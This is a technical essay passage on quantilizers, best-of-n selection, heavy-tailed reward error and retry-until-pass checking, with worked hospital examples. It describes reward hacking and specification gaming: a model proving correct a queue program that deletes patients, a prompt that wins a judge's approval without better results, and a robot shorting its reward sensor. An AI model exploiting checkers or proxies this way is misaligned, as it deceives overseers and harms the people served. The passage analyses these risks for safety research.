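Best-of-2, the mildest possible best-of-n, has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the base distribution. The policy has a smaller divergence, yet it makes the rare action ten million times more likely, while best-of-2 can at most double its probability. If the action is a disaster, the policy causes an average of one disaster per hundred uses.

Whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio, the *chi-squared divergence* is the average of the squared ratio over the base distribution, minus 1. This divergence is 1/3 for best-of-2 and about 100,000 for the policy above. The table gives the highest probability a harmful output can reach under three limits, each just loose enough to permit best-of-2 with continuous scores.

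| Base probability of the harmful output | KL divergence at most 0.19 nats | Chi-squared divergence at most 1/3 | Density ratio at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 80 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 500 billion |

Under the KL limit, a harmful output that starts out ten million times rarer can still reach about a third of the probability. So although a quantilizer's safety comes entirely from disasters being rare under the base distribution, that rarity gives hardly any protection when KL divergence is the only limit.

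Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalizing chi-squared divergence during training. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. They prove that maximizing the proxy minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. In their experiments, which included simulated traffic control and blood glucose regulation as well as language model training, the chi-squared penalty tended to be less sensitive to tuning than the KL penalty and often led to a higher true reward. The chi-squared penalty still limits rare harms less tightly than a cap on the density ratio does, as the table indicates.

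A policy with a large density ratio is also hard to reach by drawing samples and discarding some of them. Sriraman and Block use rejection sampling, meaning the classical statistical method rather than the training method of the same name. This method draws from the base distribution and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its density ratio under the target policy. If that ratio never exceeds M, the accepted draw follows the target policy exactly and takes M draws on average to get. For a policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action 1% of the time, that means about ten million draws per output. An operator choosing among a few drafts can't arrive at such a policy by accident, but training can, because it changes the probabilities directly.

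### Heavy-tailed errors

The appeal of such a policy depends on how high the rare scores are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy score into true value plus error and show that the result depends on the tail of the error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like.

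The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high score t and raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, scaling them by the same factor. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, c is 10 and t is 1,000,000. Outputs that the base distribution produces once in 10¹⁸ draws now appear once in 100,000, a density ratio of ten trillion. The average score rises by at least about 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

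If the error has a heavy tail and true value does not, the proxy score can grow without limit while true value returns to the base average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

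The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presents the same theorems, originally said it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base by its behavior. A commenter objected that training would first have to encounter the extreme scores, which would stand out as outliers. The post now says "difficult". The reply to the commenter was that the worry concerns future training methods, where people might be unable to inspect the scores.

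The post's remedy is to cap the density ratio, as quantilizers do, which according to the post still yields positive true value. The cap protects against harm but doesn't make strong selection useful. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises, because almost every extreme score then comes from an extreme error. The same should happen with best-of-n as n grows, according to the post.

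Even light-tailed errors can limit how far stricter selection raises true value if the errors aren't independent of true value. In one of the paper's counterexamples, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but only outputs of middling quality have any error. Nearly all the extreme scores then come from middling outputs, so stricter selection doesn't raise true value indefinitely.

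Current reward models don't appear to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Meta's Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, about that of best-of-n with 1.7 million draws. The researchers expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes such as financial returns. A developer could clip those rewards to a fixed range, but training would then penalize a trading system no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

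*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL limit with a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1. It assumes that the probability of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, where values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. Under these assumptions, limiting the divergence puts an upper bound on the average score. For best-of-n, this bound grows roughly as (ln n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n avoids the runaway scores that a KL limit permits.

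The best policy under this limit drops every output that scores below some threshold and weights the rest by (score − threshold)^(1/(order − 1)). At order 2, the weight is proportional to the excess over the threshold. As the order rises, the exponent approaches zero, so the weights even out and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

The theorem leaves out tails that fall as a power of t, such as the 1/t³ in the example above. The two-line proof covers those too if we replace the cost with the absolute value of the score. It then shows that the average score under best-of-n is at most n times the base average of that absolute value. Both results limit how high the proxy score can go on average, but neither shows that true value rises.

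### The objection that power and danger rise together

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn argues that quantilizing has little to offer over the base model. A single draw from a model of good human planners is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry, and selection makes both likelier. Many draws might turn up a brilliant biologist's plan, or the plan of a deceptive AI imitating one. Jermyn adds that selection is expensive for what it achieves, because choosing among 1,024 drafts supplies only 10 bits of optimization, and a larger model might do better for the same money.

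One commenter replies that quantilizers were only meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a base model, not safer than the base model itself. The commenter thinks the base model's safety matters more than the trade-off from selection, and suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to save computation.

The objection is correct that the bound on harm loosens as n grows. How much this matters depends on how rare useful outputs are compared with harmful ones. If 1 draft in 100 is excellent and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, a batch of 100 contains an excellent draft 63% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. If only 1 draft in a million is excellent, reaching the same 63% takes a million draws, and the batch will almost certainly also contain a harmful draft. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where a fairly common output is good enough, but it is a poor way to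 get the results Jermyn has in mind, which people almost never produce.

Taylor proposed a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might avoid the trade-off. According to MIRI, it would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a specified domain. Jermyn could not see how the procedure differs from ordinary quantilizing.

### The objection that a quantilizer is a small optimizer

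Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a very short output. The argument is that a quantilizer that picks from the top 2^(−b) of strategies scores as well as an optimizer that can choose any strategy it can describe in b bits, give or take a constant number of bits. If so, quantilizers should work no better as a safety measure than limiting an AI's output, an old idea that few researchers find sufficient.

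To show that the quantilizer does as well as the optimizer, suppose the base distribution gives more probability to strategies with short descriptions. The b-bit strategy that the optimizer picks then has a base probability of about 2^(−b), and a slightly stricter quantilizer will pick that strategy or one that scores as well. To show that the optimizer does as well as the quantilizer, let a short program generate a long pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution. A strategy from the top 2^(−b) of the distribution will almost certainly appear among the first few multiples of 2^b entries, and the optimizer needs only about b bits to specify that strategy's position in the list.

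The equivalence covers scores but not hidden cost. Its first half depends on a base distribution in which any short program is fairly likely, including a disastrous one. Nobody should trust that base, so the quantilizer's guarantee was already worthless there. With a base of human plans, a disastrous program can be short and still have a negligible probability. Using ten bits to pick one of 1,024 ordinary hospital plans can make a disaster at most 1,024 times likelier, whereas an optimizer free to use ten bits for any command could cause one directly.

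The constant also matters, because each additional bit doubles the factor in the bound on hidden cost, so 20 bits multiply it by about a million. A 20-bit difference may still be negligible when comparing how well two idealized agents perform.

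## Retrying and reselecting until one output is kept

The best of m independent best-of-n results is exactly a best-of-mn result. For example, a manager who draws 32 batches of 32 draft plans and keeps the best of the 32 winners ends up with the same plan as one who ranks all 1,024 together, because the highest-scoring plan overall also wins its own batch.

Choosing the best of m best-of-n winners is equivalent to best-of-mn, even when drafts repeat or tie. In the notation of Beirami and colleagues, F(y) is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y. The winner of best-of-n scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, so the best of m such winners does so with probability F(y)^(mn), which is the formula for best-of-mn.

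In the emergency department example, one session of best-of-100 returns the harmful plan with a probability of 0.1%. If the manager runs 50 such sessions and keeps the best plan overall, the effective number of draws is 5,000, and the probability becomes

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 4.9%.

Although no session exceeded 100 drafts, the risk rises because the manager compares the 50 winners. A manager who runs 50 sessions but throws away the first 49 winners unread and uses the last one still faces a risk of 0.1%.

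Density ratios multiply in the same way for other selection rules. If one rule makes no output more than A times as likely, and a second rule applied to its results makes none more than B times as likely again, the two together make no output more than AB times as likely. The logarithms of these limits therefore add. For 100 drafts and 50 sessions, the sum is 4.61 + 3.91 = 8.52, which is ln 5,000.

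KL divergences don't add like this. With continuous scores, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.62 nats from the base distribution, and best-of-50 applied to its winners has a divergence of 2.93 nats from those winners. These sum to 6.55 nats, but the two stages together are equivalent to best-of-5,000, which has a divergence of 7.52 nats from the base. For stages of m and n draws, the shortfall is (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n), or nearly one nat when both numbers are large. It occurs because the second selection favors outputs that the first had already made much more likely. An operator who adds up the divergences recorded at each stage would therefore underestimate the total.

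### Selection that is already in the model

Some of the selection may have happened before the manager draws anything. *BOND* trains a model to imitate best-of-n, makes the trained model the new base and repeats. After M rounds, the result is in theory best-of-n^M of the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024, and twenty rounds to best-of-1,048,576, although no round compares more than two answers. These figures are idealized, because training never reproduces best-of-2 perfectly and the practical version moves the base gradually. Still, the score kept rising in the paper's experiments, whereas it levelled off when training used a single fixed n. Google used a version of this procedure to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

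*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes another combination, in which developers keep using best-of-n and train the model to produce good candidates for it. The model then learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones. In either case, the guarantee for a later best-of-100 is relative to the trained model. If somebody measured the rate of harmful plans before ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 training, the factor that applies to that measurement is 102,400 (2^10 × 100).

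### A second selector with different tastes

People rarely make the final choice using the machine's score. The manager might let the simulation pick the best of 100 drafts in each of 50 sessions, then read the winners and take the one that seems most sensible. The result is no longer a best-of-5,000, but the bound of 5,000 times the base cost still holds, because its proof doesn't use the score.

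The actual risk depends on how the manager chooses among the final 50 plans. If the manager prefers the harmful plan to all others, they pick it whenever it is among the 50, and the risk is 4.9% as before. If the manager picks a finalist at random, the risk is 0.1%, the same as for a single session. If the manager can recognize the harmful plan and reject it, the risk is practically zero.

The manager may also keep running sessions, with no fixed number in mind, until a plan appeals. By *Wald's identity*, a standard result in probability, the average total harm from a random number of independent draws is the average number of draws times the average harm of each, provided the decision to stop depends only on drafts already seen. If one session winner in 20 appeals to the manager, the search takes 20 sessions, or 2,000 drafts, on average. The risk of ending with the harmful plan is then at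 most 2%.

### Retrying until something passes

With a pass/fail check, an operator usually draws one candidate at a time and stops at the first pass. Let g be the probability that a fresh candidate is correct and passes, and f the probability that it is a false pass. Each try ends the search with probability g + f. The last candidate is therefore defective with probability

f / (g + f)

if the operator is willing to retry forever. Suppose f is 0.1%. If 1% of candidates are correct, 9% of searches end in a defective output. If only 0.01% are correct, 91% do. On an impossible task, g is zero and every search ends in a defective output.

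If the operator gives up after n tries, the probability of delivering a defective output is

[f / (g + f)] × [1 − (1 − g − f)^n].

This probability is at most n·f, because each try has a probability of at most f of ending the search that way. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the matching formula for correct outputs, whose probability rises with n towards a limit of g/(g + f). The same formula applies if the operator draws all n candidates at once and submits a random one of those that pass.

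The table gives the probability of delivering a defective output when f is 0.1%.

| Share of candidates that are correct | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| None | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |

With ten tries the risk is about 1% however hard the task is, so an operator who knows f can limit the risk without knowing g. The limit works mostly because many runs end without an output. Even when 1% of candidates are correct, ten tries produce no output about 90% of the time.

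The limit does not make a pass more trustworthy. In the first row, 9% of the candidates that pass are defective, whether the pass came on the first try or the thousandth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this share from Bayes' theorem and notes that it depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate but not on the number of samples. On the impossible task, every pass is false, even one on the first try.

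Retrying without limit is rewind-and-repeat with a pass as the threshold, so it is exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to g + f. The task determines q, not the operator, and harder tasks make it smaller, so an operator who retries until something passes selects hardest on the tasks where good candidates are rarest. In the first row q is 1.1%, which allows a density ratio of 91, and in the last it is 0.1%, which allows 1,000.

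Many checkers return a graded score instead, and the operator submits the highest-scoring candidate. Iyengar shows that as n grows, the probability of a correct result approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates that pass. In the emergency department example, the probability approaches zero because the harmful plan has the top score.

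### Each failure is evidence that the task is hard

These formulas treat g and f as known. In practice the operator faces a mixture of tasks and learns something about the current one from each failure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this with two kinds of programming task. With their parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right in 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it gets them right in 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

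Under these parameters, a program that passes on the first attempt is defective 16% of the time. A failed first attempt makes it much more likely that the task is hard, so a program that passes on the second attempt is defective 42% of the time, and one that passes on the third, 58%. The figure levels off at 63%, the rate for hard tasks alone. The model and the tests stay the same between attempts, but the rate rises because the easy tasks drop out as the model solves them.

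This gives operators a reason to stop early even if computation is free. If a false pass does as much damage as a correct program does good, the second attempt in this model is still worth making, but the third has a negative expected value. For a single task with known g and f, however, every attempt has the same expected value, so the operator should either continue indefinitely or not start.

Retrying cannot lift a model's accuracy above the share of its passing outputs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also conclude that if a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above a weaker model's limit, the weaker model can never catch up by retrying, whatever the budget.

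An operator can instead repeat the check on the same candidate. If a randomized check errs at most a third of the time, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), according to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026). With 83 runs, the probability of error is therefore below 1%. The paper distinguishes this from drawing new candidates, which is a search and does not make the checker more reliable.

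The runs have to be independent, though, and a language model that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again. Iyengar models each candidate as having its own probability of acceptance and finds that a majority vote can make an accepted answer less likely to be correct. With unlimited candidates, this happens when voting multiplies the rate of false acceptances by a larger factor than the rate of true ones. Repeating a fixed set of tests usually has no effect, because the same program gets the same result each time.

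### Formal verification against an incomplete specification

A formal verifier checks a proof that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracle verifiers, which never pass an incorrect solution. That is correct if the only question is whether a proof establishes its stated theorem. For software, a person also has to turn an informal idea of what the program should do into a specification, and the verifier doesn't check that step. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns that the verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and may reject a correct one if it is too strong.

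Suppose the hospital wants a program to manage the emergency queue, and the specification requires that nobody stay in the queue for more than four hours. A program that deletes patients from the queue after three hours and 59 minutes meets this requirement. A language model could write this program and a valid proof, and the verifier would correctly accept it. In the formulas above, f is the probability that a candidate comes with a valid proof and still does something the hospital doesn't want. This probability can be well above zero even if the verifier has no bugs.

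Retrying then becomes a search that can find programs that meet the specification but not the intent. The outcome depends on how common these shortcuts are compared with intended solutions, and requiring a formal proof may make the shortcuts relatively more common. A program that schedules doctors well enough to meet the limit may be hard to write and harder to prove correct, whereas one that deletes patients takes only a few lines. If an attempt produces a valid proof of the intended program once in 10,000 times and of the shortcut once in 1,000, retrying until a proof is valid produces the shortcut 91% of the time.

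A specification can also be too strict in one place and too weak in another. If the hospital has too few doctors to see everyone within four hours, no program can satisfy the specification as intended, so any program that passes exploits an omission. A long run of failures should therefore prompt the operator to reread the specification. A rule that no patient may leave the queue untreated would stop programs from passing by removing patients, but only someone who had thought of that shortcut would add the rule.

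*Intent Formalization* (2026) places specifications on a range from partial ones, such as tests, to complete ones written in specialized languages. It argues that as developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that the code does what the user wanted. But if the specification is incomplete, the person who skips the review may be the only one who could have noticed an error it doesn't cover, such as patients disappearing from the queue.

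### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

All the bounds so far assume that each candidate is a fresh draw from the same base distribution. A manager who reads a disappointing plan and rewrites the request changes that distribution. If the new wording makes the harmful plan a 1-in-100 outcome, a single draw from the new prompt is 1,000 times as risky as a draw from the old one, and counting the drafts would not reveal the increase. As with drafts that depend on one another, the bound becomes the sum of the average cost of each attempt, given the prompt and history that produced it.

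Limiting the size of the edits doesn't fix this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a limit on prompt length, unlike a fixed n, doesn't usefully limit KL divergence, because one added line can change behavior substantially while a long addition may do little. Small edits also accumulate if the operator limits each round but not the total. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a model judge's approval rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Once such a trick is in a prompt or a stored memory, it affects every later call that uses that prompt or memory.

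In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyze how much a model can gain from having its earlier failures in context. In their analysis, each time the system identifies a step as wrong, the odds of that step fall by a constant factor in later attempts. A correct step with base probability γ takes about 1/γ independent attempts to appear, but with reliable feedback the number of attempts needed grows only as the logarithm of 1/γ.

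The same arithmetic applies to a false pass. Suppose f is 0.1% on the impossible task and every failing program starts with the same honest approach. If each rejection cuts the odds of that approach by a factor of e (about 2.7), the shortcut becomes more likely than not on the eighth attempt. The model delivers it within ten attempts with a probability of 99%, compared with 1% for ten independent draws, so a small n no longer protects the operator. On a task that does have honest solutions, rejections raise their odds and the shortcut's by the same factor, so the share of passes that are false is still f/(g + f).

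Such rapid learning requires a model that can find the earliest mistake. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model detects mistakes only in the second half of its reasoning, its chance of getting the first step right stays the same for exponentially many attempts. Feedback that reinforces steps the model wrongly classifies as correct can lower the chance of success.

The checker's error rate can also change. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study checkers that judge each step of an argument while the generator adapts to their verdicts. They construct a case in which wrongly rejecting one correct step pushes the generator towards arguments with a hidden flaw that almost never appears in the checker's training data. A low false-pass rate on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the checker would catch such arguments. They propose training the checker on the arguments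 that arise from its own decisions.

The limit of n·f can still hold when the model learns from earlier tries, but this takes a stronger condition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires the probability of a false pass on each try to be at most f, whatever has happened so far and whatever strategy the model adopts. The probability of at least one false pass in n tries is then at most n·f. A checker can meet this condition by drawing fresh random tests for each candidate, provided every defective program would fail enough of them. A fixed set of tests with a loophole doesn't meet it, because a model that has found the loophole passes every time.

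Real models learn from their failures less neatly than the theory assumes. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave two models difficult theorems to prove in Lean and varied what each was shown of its earlier attempt. When shown its own failed proof, the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B copied it in 16.6% of new attempts, compared with 0.6% when shown a failed proof of another theorem instead. For the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the figures were 60.8% and 1.6%. Seeing the failed proof therefore made the models roughly 28 and 38 times likelier, respectively, to produce it again in a single draw, even though Lean had already rejected it.

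Li and Li let each model make up to 64 attempts at 11 theorems. When the prompt included earlier failed proofs and their error messages, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for fresh attempts, though the difference was within the margin of error. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5%, compared with 75.3%. Giving the models only the error messages also had no clear advantage over fresh attempts. The experiment was small, and Qwen ran with extended reasoning switched off, so other models may benefit more from seeing their failed attempts. For these two models, starting each attempt afresh preserved the bound without measurably reducing the number of theorems solved.

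## Many selected outputs: steps, sessions and operators

A manager who runs 50 sessions of best-of-100 and keeps only the best winner has a 4.9% risk of ending up with the harmful plan. If the manager instead uses all 50 winners, one a week, the chance that at least one of them is the harmful plan is still 4.9%, because the manager has again drawn 5,000 drafts. Without selection, the manager would have used 50 ordinary drafts, with a total risk of 0.05%, so selection has multiplied the risk by nearly 100, the n of a single session. When the manager keeps only the best winner, the comparison is with a single ordinary draft, and selection multiplies the risk by almost 5,000.

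The same is true whenever harms simply add up. If the total cost of K selected outputs is the sum of their separate hidden costs, the two-line proof applies to each call, and adding the K bounds gives

E[total cost] ≤ K · n · E[c(Y)].

K ordinary drafts would have an average total cost of K · E[c(Y)], so the factor due to selection is still n. Like the drafts within one call, the calls needn't be independent as long as they have the same base distribution. But if one week's plan leaves the department short of nurses, the next week's prompt will describe an understaffed department, and the model may write riskier drafts. The bound is then n times the sum of the average base costs in the situations that actually arise.

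### A thousand hospitals

Now let 1,000 hospitals each run best-of-100 once and use the winner. Each has a risk of about 0.1%. Together they draw 100,000 drafts, so the chance that some hospital receives the harmful plan is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

On average, one hospital receives it. There is a 37% chance that none does, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. If every hospital used a single unselected draft, the chance of any harm would be 1%.

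This calculation assumes that every hospital gets its own drafts. A provider might instead save computation by storing the answer to a common request and sending it to everyone who asks. Hospitals that get separate drafts can also share a weakness. Suppose one model version in 100 writes the harmful plan once in 1,000 drafts, and the others never write it. The base risk averaged over versions is still 1 in 100,000.

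| Arrangement | Chance that any hospital is affected | Average number affected when it happens | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafts for each hospital | 63% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ten groups of 100, each sharing one winner | 1.0% | 100 | 1.0 |
| One winner for all 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Separate drafts, one model version in 100 flawed | 1.0% | 95 | 0.95 |

The expected number is the same in the first three rows because each hospital's own risk is 0.1%, regardless of how its draws relate to the others'. It is slightly lower in the last row because a flawed version sometimes produces two harmful drafts in the same batch, and only one can be selected.

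The expected number of affected hospitals is a good measure of harm only if two affected hospitals are exactly twice as bad as one. In a town with two emergency departments, where patients turned away from one can go to the other, serious harm requires both to adopt the harmful plan at once. If each department uses one ordinary draft, the probability of this is 1 in 10 billion. If each uses a separate run of best-of-100, the probability is about 1 in a million, or 100 × 100 times higher. If they share one winner, it is 1 in 1,000. Sharing drafts does not change the expected number of affected hospitals, but here it makes serious harm 1,000 times likelier than separate runs do.

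### Selecting at every step

The steps of a single plan can combine in the same way. Suppose a plan has five steps, and at each step the model has a 1% chance of writing a dangerous action. Up to four dangerous actions do no harm, because the remaining steps make up for them, but all five together leave patients untreated. Each dangerous action gets the top score for its step. Without selection, the probability of all five is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion.

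The manager could draw ten complete plans and keep the best, which raises this to at most 1 in a billion. Or the manager could draw ten candidates for each step in turn and keep the best each time. Each step is then dangerous with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and all five are dangerous with probability 0.096^5, or about 8 in a million, roughly 80,000 times the base risk. In general, selecting from n candidates at each of T steps can multiply the probability of a particular combination by up to n^T, compared with at most n for selecting once among n whole plans.

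How far apart the two methods are depends on how many dangerous actions it takes to do harm:

| Dangerous actions needed for harm | No selection | Best-of-10 over whole plans (at most) | Best-of-10 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 2.5 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 13 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 130 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,600 |
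| All 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 125,000 |

If one dangerous action is enough to cause the harm, selecting at each step is no worse than selecting among whole plans. Each additional action the harm requires makes selecting at each step roughly ten times worse by comparison. Step-by-step selection therefore adds the most risk for a manager who relies on several safeguards rarely failing together.

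Both methods generate 50 steps of text, so they take about the same amount of compute. If a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores, selecting at each step raises the score more because it finds the best of all 100,000 plans that the manager could assemble from the 50 steps. With independent, normally distributed step scores, the total rises on average by 7.7 standard deviations of a single step's score, compared with 3.4 for the best of ten whole plans. Matching 7.7 by choosing among whole plans takes about 2,000 of them, or 200 times as much text. The risk of all five dangerous actions is then at most 2 in 10 million, which is 40 times lower than with step-by-step selection.

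A chess program that picks the strongest of ten plausible human moves at every turn could beat the players it imitates, even though a human might well have made each of its moves. Each move is at most ten times likelier than under the base distribution, but a whole game of 40 moves could be up to 10^40 times likelier, so the limit on each move does very little to constrain the game's outcome.

In theory, Carey avoids compounding by treating an entire policy as one action. In the experiments, Carey ranked recorded games by their total proxy score and trained a network to imitate the top ones. The recordings included 901 hand-played games of Mountain Car, in which the player has to get a car out of a valley. Carey warns that such a network only approximates a quantilizer and may not keep a quantilizer's guarantee. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Video Pinball, the only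 one of the three games for which the theory gave any guarantee.

Training a network to imitate selected plans can bring the compounding back. Suppose the manager keeps the top tenth of whole plans by score, and every plan with at least one dangerous action is in that tenth. Each of the five steps is then dangerous in 10% of the plans kept, but all five are dangerous in only 1 in a billion. A network that learned how often each action occurs at each step, but not which actions occur together, would write all five dangerous actions in 1 in 100,000 plans. This is the same risk as selecting at every step, even though the manager selected whole plans. A network that takes the earlier steps into account could avoid this.

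### Taylor's repeated games

A repeated game, in which an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, is a plan with very many steps. The factor of n^T explains MIRI's warning about ordinary quantilizers in such games. Taylor examined one way to avoid this problem, which is to assume that the games are independent and that the score and hidden cost of the whole sequence are sums over the games. Under those assumptions, quantilizing each game separately multiplies the expected total cost by at most 1/q.

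To see how much difference the assumption makes, suppose the manager needs 100 weekly plans whose scores are independent and normally distributed. The table gives gains in standard deviations of one plan's score.

| Rule | Limit on the increase in any hidden cost | Limit if costs add up | Average gain per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from the top tenth of drafts each week | 10^100 | 10 | 1.75 |
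| Pick from the top tenth of complete 100-week schedules | 10 | 10 | 0.175 |
| Discard the worst 2.3% of drafts each week | 10 | 1.02 | 0.055 |

Without the additive assumption, the manager has to choose between a meaningless guarantee and a gain hardly worth having. The second rule also requires all 100 plans to be ready at the start. If harms add up, the manager can use the first rule and gain ten times as much as under the second, with the same limit on harm. This advantage grows as the square root of the number of games, so it matters most for long-running systems.

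Whether the assumption is true depends on the hospital, and a manager can easily get it wrong. Each weekly plan might move one nurse from assessing new arrivals to discharging patients, which shortens the predicted wait and does no damage in any single week. After ten weeks, nobody is left to notice that a new arrival is having a heart attack. No single plan is responsible for that harm, so adding up the harm from each week separately leaves it out.

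### Everitt's corrupt states

The nurse example also breaks the assumption that games are independent, because each plan changes the department the next one starts from. The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study MDPs with corrupt states, where the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

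In their simplest version, the agent can remain in any state indefinitely. It wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there for good. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose a share ε of all states is corrupt, and good states are common enough that at least a share 1 − δ passes the threshold. Then at most ε/(1 − δ) of the passing states are corrupt, and the others are worth at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

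δ · [1 − ε/(1 − δ)].

The best threshold is 1 − √ε, which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √ε)² per time step. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968, about 3.2% of states pass, and at most about 3.2% of those are corrupt. The agent then loses at most about 0.06 per time step compared with an ideal agent, while an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly all the reward. This is the ordinary quantilizer guarantee with a uniform base distribution, because choosing among 3.2% of the states makes any corrupt state at most 32 times as likely to be chosen.

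This quantilizing agent selects only once, so its risk doesn't add up over repeated draws, but an unlucky choice is permanent. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four other squares, depending on the version, had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got stuck on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward below 0.04 in all three versions. With four good squares, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 depending on its threshold, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing evenly among the four good squares and the corrupt one.

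With only one good square, all three thresholds admit the same two squares, so in theory the threshold should have made no difference. Choosing evenly between the two would average 0.45, but the agent scored 0.05 to 0.38. Presumably it did not choose evenly.

In most real problems the agent can't stay in one state and has to choose a policy. Extending the method by picking at random among the policies with the highest observed reward typically gives no good guarantee, as Everitt and colleagues explain. If many routes lead into and out of one corrupt state, most of the top policies may collect the same false reward in different ways. Similarly, a language model could write a thousand differently worded plans that all turn patients away, in which case the base risk is already high.

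Their solution is to count the states that a policy draws its reward from. Each state contributes the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the observed reward. The agent looks for policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, with every state in a set contributing a fair share. It then picks a state at random from all the sets combined and follows the policy whose set contains that state. A policy that draws on nine states is therefore nine times as likely to be chosen as one that depends on a single state, and its nine states are less likely to all be corrupt than that single state is.

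The guarantee for this version is often weak. An agent that spends four fifths of its time travelling between rewarding states is guaranteed no more than 0.2 reward per time step. The method also requires estimating the value of every policy, and a grid of 25 squares with five possible moves has about 3 × 10^17 fixed policies. Everitt and colleagues say the general agent is for theoretical purposes only. They also assume that the agent's actions can't change which states are corrupt, and list the case where they can as an open question.

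### Kosoy's quantilal policies

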